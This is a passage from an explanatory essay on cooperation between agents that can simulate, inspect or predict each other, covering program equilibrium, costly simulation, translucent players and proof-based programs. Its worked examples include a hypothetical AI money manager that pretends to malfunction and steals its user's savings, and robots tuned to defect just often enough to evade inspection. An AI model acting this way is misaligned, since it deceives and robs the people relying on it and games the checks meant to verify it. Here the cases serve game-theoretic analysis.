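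A game with three pirates and 30 gold pieces shows why simulation can't match text comparison without the shared sequence. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects takes 14, and those left behind get nothing. Two pirates can prevent this by each hiring a lawyer, and then everyone gets 9 regardless of what the third does, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

With programs that compare texts, universal cooperation is easy to sustain. If pirate 1 submits an unexpected text, the other two programs detect it and hire lawyers, which leaves pirate 1 with 9 instead of 10. Suppose instead that the programs can only simulate each other, and each has its own private random numbers. Pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, decided by a random number that stays fixed throughout any one chain of simulations. Each of the other programs then sees a defection with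 probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 actually does. Both hire lawyers only 9 times in 16. Pirate 1 averages 13 the rest of the time and 10.75 overall, so it gains by deviating. If the others punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs that only simulate each other can sustain universal cooperation in this game, however their owners arrange the simulations.

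The gap between the two methods arises because a text comparison detects that a player has submitted a different program, while a simulation detects only what that program does on one occasion. This makes no difference in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. In those games, simulation without shared randomness again sustains all feasible payoffs above the minimax values. The Prisoner's Dilemma between the two charities is one such game, since a grant costs the giver 1 and brings the recipient 3 whatever else happens.

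### Simulating the whole encounter

A single device could run the whole encounter and show the result to everyone, instead of each program running the others. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) begins with a version of this that doesn't work. Two agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and before they act, the device shows them a simulation of themselves playing it. The simulated agents see no simulation, so any agent that sees one can infer that it is real, that nobody will respond to its choice, and that it should therefore defect.

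The device works if the simulated agents also have one. Those agents first watch a simulation of themselves, in which another pair watches a further simulation, and so on. To keep this from going on forever, each request to simulate has a small chance of failing, say 1 per cent, and when one fails, the agents at that level have to act without seeing a simulation. An agent that has watched 40 nested simulations can't tell whether it is real or is the forty-first layer of a stack that another agent is watching.

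This turns a one-shot game into the equivalent of a repeated one. The deepest pair acts first, with no history, like players in round one. The pair above sees one round of play, the pair above that sees two, and the real pair acts last. Let *p* be the probability that the device agrees to simulate. Any pair of strategies earns the same average payoffs with the device as in a repeated game that continues after each round with probability *p*, even though only the real pair's actions bring payoffs, whereas every round of a repeated game counts. Round *k* of the simulated sequence is the real one with probability *p*^(*k*−1)(1 − *p*). In the repeated game, play reaches round *k* with probability *p*^(*k*−1), and scaling the payoffs so that the weights add up to 1 gives round *k* the same weight, *p*^(*k*−1)(1 − *p*).

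Agents can then sustain cooperation with the grim-trigger strategy, under which an agent cooperates until it sees a defection and defects from then on. With a 1 per cent refusal rate, an agent about to act has a 1 per cent chance of being real. Kovarik and colleagues show that most of the competing theories about how to form beliefs in such a situation give this figure. With the standard payoffs, an agent that defects earns 3 if it is real. If it is simulated, each agent above it defects in response, and the real payoff is 0. Defecting is therefore worth 0.03 on average, against 2 for cooperating. The strategy sustains cooperation as long as the refusal rate is at most 2/3, the same threshold as for `echo`.

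The folk theorem for repeated games carries over, including its unpleasant outcomes. For example, one agent could insist on defecting while the other cooperates whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten, and threaten to defect permanently if the other does not comply. With the standard payoffs and a 1 per cent refusal rate, the victim would average about 1.7 and the extorter about 2.1. Kovarik and colleagues expect this to be less of a problem in practice, because nobody has to delegate a decision to an agent that the device can simulate, and a player will probably refuse to do so unless it expects to do better than in the ordinary game. Being able to refuse protects players from ending up worse off than in that game, but the gains can still be shared very unequally.

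All of this assumes that agents can't tell a simulation from the real thing, which is a strong assumption about capable agents. The device also needs a runnable copy of every agent. Cooper and colleagues describe their programs, which use shared random numbers, as very roughly a way for the agents to do the same job without a central device.

### When only one side can look, and looking costs money

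If only one player can run the other, no regress arises. But running a program properly takes effort, and the player who can look may decide not to bother. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, examine this with a story about Alice, who has $100,000 in savings, and Bobble, a company that offers her an AI system to manage it. If the system cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which they split. If it defects, it pretends to malfunction and takes everything. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

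| | System cooperates | System defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice walks out, because Bobble would gain by cheating anyone who trusted it. If Bobble shares enough of the code, Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the system in a closed environment and report what it will do. She then trusts Bobble if the programmer reports "cooperate" and walks out if the programmer reports "defect".

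One might expect Alice to simulate every time and Bobble to cooperate every time, but that isn't stable. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust blindly, and if she trusted blindly, Bobble would defect. In equilibrium both randomise. Let *d* be the probability that Bobble submits a system that defects:

- If Alice trusts blindly, she averages 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = 25 − 125*d*.
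- If she simulates, she averages 25(1 − *d*) − 7 = 18 − 25*d*.

Alice is willing to mix simulating and trusting blindly only if they have equal expected payoffs, which gives *d* = 7 per cent. Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating and $150,000 by defecting, but the larger sum only if Alice trusts blindly. Its expected payoffs are equal when she trusts blindly with probability 25/150 = 1/6, so she simulates with probability 5/6. On average, Alice gains $16,250 compared with walking out, and Bobble gains $25,000. Bobble gets away with a theft about 1.2 per cent of the time, when it defects and Alice hasn't simulated it.

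The price of simulation affects this in an odd way. If it falls from $7,000 to $1,000, Bobble defects only 1 per cent of the time and Alice's gain rises to $23,750, but she simulates exactly as often as before. Her rate of 5/6 has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs don't include the cost of simulation. Making inspection cheaper therefore makes the inspected party behave better, without producing any more inspections. (This holds for any cost up to $20,000, where Alice's gain disappears.)

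The old outcome is also still possible. If Bobble defects at least 72 per cent of the time, Alice does best to walk out without looking, and Bobble then has no reason to change.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that the benefit extends to games in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the ordinary game if the simulated player could openly commit to an action. Except in some of these games with tied payoffs, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. In other words, simulation helps when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to a better outcome for both.

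### When simulation does harm

But in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator, at the other player's expense. For example, if two players each pick a number and the first wins when the numbers match, the second has good reason to keep its program secret.

It can also hurt the simulator, even when simulation is free and voluntary. In this game the row player may simulate the column player:

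| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player always does better with Left, so the row player plays Down and gets 2. If the row player simulates, the column player in effect moves first. It can choose Right, knowing that the row player will see this and reply with Up. The row player then gets 1 and the column player gets 2, so the row player would prefer to be known as unable to simulate. Free simulation adds this second equilibrium, and if someone pays the row player to simulate, the original one disappears.

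Kovařík and colleagues also describe a case in which simulation leaves both sides worse off. Two people can start a business together and earn 100 each. The second then protects their profits with a random four-letter password, which the first could try to guess to steal the money. With 456,976 possible passwords and prison for a wrong guess, the first person won't try, so the business goes ahead. If the first person can easily simulate the second's choice of password, the theft is certain to succeed. The second foresees this and refuses the partnership, so both end up with nothing.

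It is hard in general to determine whether simulation will help in a given game. In some games an intermediate simulation cost is best, because one player won't take part if simulation never happens and the other won't take part if it always does.

### Learning the probabilities but not the action

Alice's programmer reported exactly what the system was going to do. If the system chooses by a random draw at the moment of action, the programmer would also have to predict the draw, which may be impossible. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *pure-strategy simulation*, which reveals the exact action the agent will take, from *mixed-strategy simulation*, which reveals only the probabilities with which it acts.

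Pure-strategy and mixed-strategy simulation can give very different results in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Bob sends a robot that picks each move with probability 1/3, using its own random number generator. With pure-strategy simulation, Alice learns the coming move and wins every time. With mixed-strategy simulation, she learns only that each move has probability 1/3, which gives her no advantage. If Bob instead owns three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, and picks one at random to send, both kinds of simulation reveal the move. The usefulness of mixed-strategy simulation therefore depends on whether the agent randomizes during play or its owner randomizes beforehand.

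The difference turns out to be fatal in a trust game much like Alice's and Bobble's. Alice can lend Bob $100,000, and his robot then decides whether to split a profit of $40,000 with her or keep her money. Simulation costs her $2,000. In thousands of dollars, again with Alice's payoff first:

| | Alice walks out | Alice trusts partially | Alice trusts fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 20, 20 |
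| **Robot defects** | 0, 0 | −25, 25 | −100, 100 |

Leave out the middle column for now. With pure-strategy simulation, both players gain, as before. With mixed-strategy simulation, cooperation unravels as follows.

1. Suppose Bob means to send a robot that always cooperates. He notices that one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time would do better for him. If Alice simulates it, she expects 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = 18.8 from trusting it, so she won't walk out over a 1 per cent risk.
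2. The same reasoning takes him lower. At a cooperation rate of 85 per cent, Alice expects 2 from trusting the robot, which just covers the cost of having simulated it.
3. He can go lower still, because by the time Alice decides, she has already spent the $2,000 and can't get it back. She will trust any robot that gives her an expected payoff of at least 0, which means a rate of 100/120, or about 83.3 per cent. (The paper prints 83.5 per cent, but its own payoffs give 83.3.)
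4. That robot earns Bob about 33 whenever Alice trusts it, compared with 20 for a fully cooperative one, and it does so whether she has simulated it or not. He therefore has no reason ever to send anything more cooperative.
5. Alice can work this out too. Simulating now brings her 0 at best, minus the $2,000, so she doesn't simulate.
6. That leaves the game without simulation. If she trusts blindly, Bob sends a robot that always defects. So she walks out, and both get 0.

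Pure-strategy simulation avoids this problem because a robot that defects 1 per cent of the time gets caught exactly when it is about to defect. Bob therefore gains nothing from small amounts of cheating if Alice simulates his robot.

Restoring the middle column rescues some cooperation. Alice can now trust Bob partially, for instance by registering the business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks, and the robot can't tell which kind of trust it has received. Bob again starts shaving his robot's cooperation rate, but he has to stop sooner. Let *x* be that rate. Alice prefers full trust to partial trust only if

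20*x* − 100(1 − *x*) ≥ 10*x* − 25(1 − *x*),

which means that *x* is at least 75/85, or about 88.2 per cent (the paper prints 88.3). Below that, an Alice who has simulated switches to partial trust, and Bob's average falls from about 29 to about 12. He therefore stays at 88.2 per cent, where Alice expects roughly 5.9 from the robot, enough to make simulation worth paying for.

If Alice were sure of facing this robot, she would save the fee by not simulating, so she still needs a reason to simulate. In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues describe, Bob usually sends the 88.2 per cent robot but sometimes sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise gives partial trust without simulating. With these payoffs, Bob sends the defecting robot 8 per cent of the time and Alice simulates about 31 per cent of the time. She gains about $3,400 on average and Bob about $17,200,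 compared with the $20,000 each that honest dealing would bring.

Partial trust helps because it offers a better ratio of reward to risk. Alice can gain 10 or lose 25 under partial trust, a ratio of 0.4, compared with 20 and 100 under full trust, a ratio of 0.2. Without a better ratio, partial trust would be no better than a mixture of full trust and walking out, and Bob could ignore it. It also matters that the robot doesn't know how far Alice trusts it. The paper proves that if the simulated player sees the simulator's choice before acting, and never picks a reply that is worse for both players than another available reply, then mixed-strategy simulation creates no equilibrium that is better for both.

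The weaker kind of simulation is sometimes better. The business partner with the password would have nothing to fear from someone who could learn only that all 456,976 passwords were equally likely. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games where the simulated agent needs privacy, mixed-strategy simulation does more good than pure-strategy simulation.

A player who can run a copy of an agent's program may be able to predict the agent's action, or may only be able to estimate the probability of each action. Running the copy with fresh random numbers gives one sample of the agent's behaviour, and many runs give a good estimate of the probabilities. To learn the action itself, the player needs either an agent that makes no random draws or the same random numbers that the agent will use. If a language model picks its words partly at random, others can by default only estimate its probabilities.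 Its owner can let them predict its action by fixing the seed, the starting number from which the computer generates its random sequence, and sharing it with them.

Alice fails even with complete knowledge of the probabilities, while `echo` succeeds with a single fresh sample because it has no discretion. It copies whatever the simulation returns, so each percentage point of defection by its opponent reduces the cooperation that opponent receives. Alice does whatever is best for her once she has the result, and Bob exploits that. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives an example of a simulator bound in the same way as `echo`. One player can keep $3 or send it to another, who receives double and can either be greedy and keep the whole $6 or be fair and return $4. If the first player's program sends the money after one fair simulation, the second player can profit by being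 greedy a quarter of the time. If the program runs two simulations and sends the money only when both are fair, the second player can't profit from any rate of greed.

The same device would work for Alice in the game without partial trust, but she needs four runs. Suppose she is bound to trust the robot only if it cooperates in all four. A robot that cooperates with probability *x* then earns Bob *x*⁴(100 − 80*x*) on average, which is highest when *x* is 1. He would earn 19.5 instead of 20 at 95 per cent, and about 16 at the 83.3 per cent that made the earlier arrangement fail. But Alice has now made a commitment of her own, which she will be tempted to break before the first run or after the robot has cooperated in three. Bob will respond to her commitment only if he can tell that it binds her.

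## The view that foreseeing behaviour is enough, with or without the code

Alice is a person, so Bob has no code to read or run. He can still judge whether she will keep to her four-run rule, perhaps from how she has treated other borrowers. Philosophers and economists who wrote about cooperation between people had only this kind of access to consider, and some argued that it is enough. They held that a commitment benefits the agent if others can predict the agent's behaviour accurately enough, whatever they base their prediction on. How accurate it must be depends on the stakes. For the two charities, several rather different theories give the same minimum, a one-in-three chance that others will notice a change of plan and respond to it.

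### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tries to derive moral constraints from self-interest alone. He compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always takes the action that is best for it given what the others do, so it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with partners it expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. The thesis *Morals by Convention* describes this as a strategy of conditional cooperation and notes that it requires predicting what others will do.

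MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, outlines the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the disposition, because agents who have it do best when dealing with one another. Second, once an agent has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

Gauthier begins with transparent agents, who know each other's dispositions for certain. Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes two competing arguments in this part of the book, one that Gauthier rejects and one that he endorses. The rejected argument favours straightforward maximising because defecting earns 1 more whatever the partner does. Gauthier objects that this holds the partner's behaviour fixed while the agent's disposition varies. Others will not cooperate with an agent they can see is a straightforward maximiser, so it gets 0, while constrained maximisers cooperate with each other and get 2 each.

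Real people are not transparent, and Gauthier thought that an argument confined to transparent agents would lose much of its interest. He therefore assumed that people are *translucent*: others can tell their dispositions with less than certainty but better than by guessing. Mistakes now have a price, which depends on three probabilities:

- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
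- *q* is the chance that a straightforward maximiser who meets a constrained one manages to exploit it.
- *r* is the chance that a randomly chosen partner is a constrained maximiser.

With the charities' payoffs, a constrained maximiser averages 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* and a straightforward one averages 3*rq*. The constrained maximiser does better if

*p*/*q* > 3/2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*) = 1 + 1/(2*r*).

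Gauthier states the inequality for any Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs scaled so that exploiting a partner is worth 1, mutual cooperation u″, mutual defection u′, and being exploited 0. The condition is *p*/*q* > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − *r*)u′/[*r*(u″ − u′)]. For the charities, u″ = 3/4 and u′ = 1/4.

If constrained maximisers make up half the population, they must recognise each other more than twice as often as straightforward maximisers exploit them in order to do better than straightforward maximisers. The ratio must be above six if they make up a tenth of the population, and above 1.5 even if they make up nearly all of it. An agent that trusts everybody always does worse than a straightforward maximiser, because *p* and *q* are then both 1 and the ratio is only 1.

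*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) extends the calculation to accidental exploitation and discusses which values the probabilities can take. Such exploitation can happen between two constrained maximisers, when one recognises the other and cooperates but the other misjudges its partner and defects. In the charities' game this does no harm on average, because the defector gains 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Suppose each charity judges any partner's disposition correctly with probability *a*, independently of the partner's judgement, and *r* is the proportion of partners who are constrained maximisers. The condition becomes *a*/(1 − *a*) > 1 + 1/(2*r*). A charity needs to be right more than two-thirds of the time if half its partners are constrained maximisers, and more than about 86 per cent of the time if one in ten is.

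Franssen's main objection is that the argument works only for a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. The inequality takes *r* as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, *r* is the result of those choices. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, constrained maximising pays only if more than a sixth of the population already practise it. Below that figure each newcomer does better as a straightforward maximiser, so cooperation cannot start there, even though it would be sustained in a population above the threshold.

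### Frank on signals of character

Gauthier says little about how people come to recognise each other's dispositions. The economist Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), proposes that they do so largely through signs of emotion. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating tends to show it by blushing or by a change in voice, and has little control over either. Frank borrows from biology the principle that a signal is informative if it is hard to fake. Rivals can infer from a toad's deep croak that it is large, because small toads can't easily produce one.

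The signals are imperfect, since some honest people look shifty and some cheats look honest. An observer therefore has to decide how much evidence to demand, and gathering it takes effort. Frank concludes that honest and dishonest people will coexist. To see why, suppose that a careful inspection lowers a cooperator's payoff by 0.5 and always lets them find another cooperator. A cooperator who inspects gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. One who doesn't gets 2*h* − (1 − *h*) = 3*h* − 1, where *h* is the share of cooperators. These payoffs are equal when *h* is 5/6. Below that share, cooperators inspect, defectors can pair only with each other and earn 0, and honesty spreads. Above it, cooperators stop inspecting, defectors earn 1 more than they do, and dishonesty spreads. The population settles at about 83 per cent honest. Alice's position with Bobble was similar, since her inspections also had to be worth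 the effort.

### Beliefs about what would follow a switch

Gauthier and Frank treat the chance of recognition as a fact about a population, whereas Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, treat it as part of what each player believes. In their opening example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suppose that suing brings $1 million and being sued costs $3 million, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the discussion may leak. If each firm believes that a decision to sue has a 40 per cent chance of reaching the other, which would then sue back, it expects suing to bring $1 million but cost an average of $1.2 million, so neither firm sues. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might therefore both benefit from spying on each other.

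Standard game theory holds a player's beliefs about the others fixed when comparing the player's possible actions. Halpern and Pass instead give the player *counterfactual beliefs*, one for each action it could switch to, about what the others would do if it switched. A player is rational if it expects its intended action to earn at least as much as any alternative, judging the intended action by what it thinks the others are doing and each alternative by the counterfactual belief for that switch.

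They decided against modelling the leaks as moves in a larger game. A firm that changes its plans after a leak might see the new plans leak too, and so on without end, and the modeller would have to specify how likely each leak is. Counterfactual beliefs avoid this by describing only the final outcome, but the theory then doesn't explain how the news travels. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had left out the same explanation in 1947, when they discussed a player who somehow "finds out" the other's strategy and added that "the basis for this knowledge does not concern us".

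If players could believe anything about each other's responses, almost any action would be defensible. Halpern and Pass limit this by requiring *common counterfactual belief of rationality*, which means that each player is rational, believes that the others would still be rational even if it switched strategies, believes that the others believe this in turn, and so on. They prove that the strategies consistent with this requirement are those that survive repeated elimination. Each round removes every strategy whose best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other strategy, counting only the opponents' remaining strategies. This eliminates neither strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating can earn 2 and defecting can earn as little as 0, so a player may reasonably cooperate. If players instead believe that the others would carry on unchanged after a switch,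 the requirement reduces to the usual one, and only defection survives.

The elimination can remove many options in other games. Suppose two players each announce a whole number from 1 to 10. Both receive the lower number, and whoever announced the higher one gets an extra 0.5. Announcing 1 earns exactly 1, while any other number earns at least 1.5, so 1 is eliminated. Announcing 2 then earns exactly 2, while any higher number earns at least 2.5, so 2 is eliminated too. Repeating this step eliminates every number except 10.

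In this game, two programs that compare texts could keep both players at 2 by announcing 1 whenever the other text differs, since a deviator would then get at most 1.5. Halpern and Pass's requirement excludes that outcome because no rational player would carry out the punishment: announcing 1 is always worse for the player than announcing anything else. A program can be written to carry out a punishment that its owner would not want to carry out, since nobody reconsiders once it is running. A player who only foresees the other's behaviour has to consider what the other would want to do. However, unlike Tennenholtz and Kalai and colleagues, Halpern and Pass do not need to assume that the players know each other's programs.

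### The detection threshold

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, apply the idea to games that experimenters have studied with human subjects. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs *c* and gives the other player *b*. Consider a player who intends to cooperate and believes that

- the other will cooperate with probability β, and
- if the player switches to defecting, the other will detect this with probability α and defect in response.

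If the player cooperates, it expects β*b* − *c*. If it switches, it saves *c*, but the chance that the other cooperates falls from β to (1 − α)β, so it expects (1 − α)β*b*. Cooperating is at least as good when β*b* − *c* ≥ (1 − α)β*b*, which simplifies to

αβ*b* ≥ *c*.

The left side is the benefit that a switch puts at risk and the right side is what it saves. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the minimum for α depends on β as follows:

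| Chance that the other cooperates (β) | Minimum chance of detection (α) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 |
| below 1/3 | none is high enough |

A pessimist needs a higher chance of detection than an optimist because detection can only take away cooperation that the player would otherwise have received. At β = 1 the minimum chance is *c*/*b*, so if a grant were worth 10 to the recipient instead of 3, a 10 per cent chance of detection would be enough.

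At β = 1, the minimum of one third for α is equivalent to the limit of 2/3 on ε in `echo`. If an opponent switches from always cooperating to always defecting, `echo` still cooperates only when it answers without looking, so its probability of cooperating falls from 1 to ε. It therefore responds to the switch with probability α = 1 − ε, and 1 − ε ≥ 1/3 means that ε ≤ 2/3.

Gauthier's inequality contains the same threshold of one third. When everyone else is a constrained maximiser, it requires *p*/*q* to be above 1.5, so *q* must be less than two-thirds of *p*. The inequality therefore holds only if an agent that becomes a straightforward maximiser loses more than a third of the cooperation it used to receive. In each case, withdrawing cooperation saves 1 and puts 3 at risk, so others need to respond at least one time in three.

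### The comparison with human experiments

Capraro and Halpern wanted to explain why people often cooperate in one-shot games with strangers. They derived similar conditions for three other games, including the public goods game. In that game, each of *N* players has a dollar and can put it into a pool, and each dollar in the pool pays every player a fraction ρ of a dollar. Contributing is rational when αβρ(*N* − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ. If each dollar pays everyone 40 cents, α is 0.3 and β is 0.8, a player should keep the dollar in a group of seven but contribute it in a group of eight. A larger group has more people who might notice a switch and withhold their own money.

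In the Traveler's Dilemma, two travellers claim compensation for identical damaged luggage. Both receive the lower claim, except that the lower claimant gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty of the same size. In Bertrand competition, several sellers name a price and the cheapest takes the whole market. Capraro and Halpern list the patterns that experimenters have found:

| Game | More cooperation with | Less cooperation with |
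|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | a larger benefit | a larger cost |
| Public goods | a larger return, more players | |
| Traveler's Dilemma | | a larger bonus and penalty |
| Bertrand competition | | more sellers, a higher minimum price |

If people's values of α and β are spread over the whole range, the conditions imply every one of these patterns, since whatever lowers the threshold brings more people above it. (The threshold printed for the Traveler's Dilemma is too generous when α is below one half. With α at 0, a bonus of $50 and claims of up to $100, it would allow a traveller who is sure that the other will claim $100 to do the same, although claiming $99 would bring $149. The direction of the effect is right all the same.)

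The theory could also explain a puzzle from Shafir and Tversky's experiments, in which 90 per cent of people defected when they knew the other player's choice but only 63 per cent did when they didn't know it. Once the other player has visibly chosen, switching can't affect that choice, so α is 0. But this would imply that everyone defects, and 10 per cent of people didn't.

Some rival theories fit the evidence less well. One well-known model, in which players make random errors, predicts at most 50 per cent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but experimenters have found nearly 80 per cent when the benefit was ten times the cost. However, Charness and Rabin's model, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, implies all the patterns in the table without assuming any detection. The patterns are therefore weak evidence that people think of themselves as translucent.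 Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that several factors probably contribute to cooperation, and that nobody had measured α directly when they wrote.

### When the belief in detection is correct

In most of these experiments, strangers dealt with each other anonymously through computers, so they couldn't detect each other's changes of mind and the true value of α was 0. Capraro and Halpern note this and suggest that people carry their beliefs over from everyday life, where others do read their faces and react, into a laboratory where the beliefs are "arguably inappropriate". Even in everyday life, people seem to exaggerate how well others can read them. Capraro and Halpern cite experiments by Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies.

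This doesn't matter for explaining human behaviour, because people act on false beliefs as readily as on true ones, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to rely on an agent's commitment. Two charities that falsely believe in detection will both cooperate and get 2 each, but either could get 3 by discovering the truth before the other does.

Experience may not correct such beliefs. The longer version of the paper, Capraro and Halpern (2018), defines a *translucent equilibrium*, in which players' beliefs about how often others cooperate are accurate and everyone responds rationally to their own beliefs. Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection qualify in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An outcome in which one player certainly cooperates and the other certainly defects doesn't, because nothing the cooperator could believe about detection would justify giving up 1 for no benefit. But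 the definition requires only β to be accurate, not α. If everyone intends to cooperate and does, nobody sees what follows a switch to defection, so a false belief about it can last indefinitely. An agent that occasionally defected as an experiment, and counted how often its partners responded, would discover the error. Software trained by trial and error on its actual payoffs presumably would too.

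α is really above the threshold only if the other player learns about the switch before acting and then acts on that information. Detection afterwards can also protect cooperation, but it does so by changing the payoffs. Capraro and Halpern allow for this by adding an observer for each player, who represents the player's social circle and may learn how the player behaved. Being seen to defect then directly lowers the player's payoff, even if the partner never responds.

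If Ashby and Brook run identical delegates, whatever one computes the other will compute too, so α is 1 without any detection when the question is what their shared program should do. But program equilibrium concerns whether an owner should replace a delegate with a different one. If Brook's owner does this, Ashby's copy stays as it was, and the replacement goes unanswered unless something detects it. Running identical delegates is therefore not enough to provide the α that program equilibrium needs.

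### Cooperation based on a single number

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues show how players can use similarity without seeing each other's code. Before acting, each program receives one number that measures how different the two programs are, and it uses that number to choose its action.

Suppose each charity submits a program with a threshold, the largest reading at which it will still cooperate. Both programs receive the same reading, which is the gap between their thresholds plus a random error equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, no reading exceeds them, so both programs always cooperate and each charity gets 2. If Brook lowers its threshold to 0.9 to cooperate slightly less often, the gap raises every reading by 0.1. Ashby's program then cooperates 90 per cent of the time and Brook's 80 per cent, which gives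 Brook 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9. Brook's cooperation has fallen by 20 percentage points and Ashby's by 10, a response rate of one half, which is above the one third that makes cheating unprofitable. Raising the threshold doesn't help Brook either, since any gap makes Ashby's program cooperate less.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that players who see only such a number can reach the same cooperative outcomes as players with full access to each other's code. In the extreme case where the number is 0 for identical programs and 1 for all others, a program that cooperates only at 0 is `match`.

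Here α has a definite source, because replacing a program changes the reading and the other program responds to the reading. But the reading has to reflect the differences that matter. If the procedure compared the two programs' behaviour only on a sample of readings, Brook could collect 3 by defecting outside the sample, a weakness of any finite set of tests. To prevent this, whoever takes the measurement may need the programs' full text, or the ability to run them on inputs their owners can't anticipate. So the players can do without the code only because someone else has had access to it.

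### Whether a disposition that agents can fake still counts

Frank's signals can be abused in the same way. A cheat who learned to blush at the right moment would be trusted without having to be honest. In Gauthier's terms, faking raises *q*, the rate at which straightforward maximisers pass as constrained ones. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers who recognise each other 80 per cent of the time. The argument for joining them then holds as long as *q* is below 40 per cent. If practice raises *q* from 10 to 30 per cent, constrained maximising is still the better choice, but at 50 per cent it no longer is. The argument can therefore hold despite a good deal of faking, provided that others still respond differently enough to the genuine disposition and the imitation.

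Defenders add that the difficulty of faking also matters. If straightforward maximisers could pass as often as genuine constrained ones, with *q* also at 80 per cent, they would average 1.2 and constrained maximisers 0.4. Faking would still not be worthwhile if keeping it up lowered their payoff by more than 0.8 per encounter. Frank trusts signals that people find hard to control for this reason, since the easiest way for most people to look honest over a long acquaintance is to be honest. Gauthier holds that constrained maximisers have to develop their ability to detect the dispositions of others, and that those who neglect it will not benefit from their own disposition.

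Frank's reply is harder to apply to software. A program does not blush, and its owner can easily make it output any words, so friendly language from a charity's delegate is little evidence of how it will act. Good conduct while the stakes are low is nearly as easy to produce. The owner would have to offer a sign that a defecting program could not produce, or could not produce easily, such as a reading from a measuring procedure that both sides trust.

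An agent can also be sincere when others examine it and still change its mind later. In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka illustrated the difficulty with an offer of a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon that will make them ill for a day. The money arrives before the time comes to drink, which leaves no reason to drink, and a rational person who foresees this may be unable to form the intention. Critics of Gauthier make the same point against his second step, arguing that an agent may benefit from having the disposition to cooperate and also from dropping it once its partner has committed itself. Gauthier replies that someone who would drop the disposition whenever doing so was advantageous never had it, and would get only what straightforward maximisers get from partners who can tell the difference. A program can satisfy his condition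 more easily than a person can, because it does not reconsider unless its code contains an instruction to do so. But its partners have only a forecast of its behaviour, and they would still have to know that the code contains no such instruction.

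## The view that only proof is enough

A forecast of a program's behaviour leaves open the possibility that the code contains an instruction to reconsider, and a proof can rule that out. If Alice had a proof that Bob's robot cooperates whatever numbers its random generator produces, she wouldn't need any trial runs. The proof would concern what the robot does, so it wouldn't matter how Bob's programmer had worded the code. Nobody can exploit a program that cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate, provided the proof system is *sound*, meaning it proves only true statements.

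Each program described so far lacks something on this list. An added comment makes `match` fail, and a program that always defects gains a little from `echo`. But two copies of `match` cooperate without proving anything, so the view that only proof is enough is not literally true. A more defensible view is that only proof combines safety with tolerance of rewording, and covers every case rather than a sample.

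### A program that demands proof

Critch and colleagues call their agent that demands proof DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Here it will be `prove`:

```
prove(other_program):
    search all texts of at most k characters for a proof
        that other_program(my_own_text) returns C
    if the search finds one:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The number *k* is the program's budget. The program goes through the texts in alphabetical order and runs a proof checker on each, so the search always ends. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) or an extension of it. Axioms about numbers can yield theorems about programs because a number can encode a program's text, as in Peters and Szentes's contracts.

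Simple opponents cause no difficulty. There is a fairly short proof that a constant cooperator will cooperate, and `prove` finds it if *k* is large enough. When *k* is 10, no proof fits, so `prove` defects against everyone. There is no proof that a constant defector will cooperate, so `prove` defects against it for every *k*.

If both charities submit `prove` and *k* is large enough, both copies find a proof and cooperate. This result is not obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. `echo` escapes from this kind of circle by sometimes answering without looking, but `prove` has no such instruction. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, with five minutes for discussion in small groups, and about 95 per cent wrongly answered that both searches would run out and both programs would defect.

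### Löb's theorem, step by step

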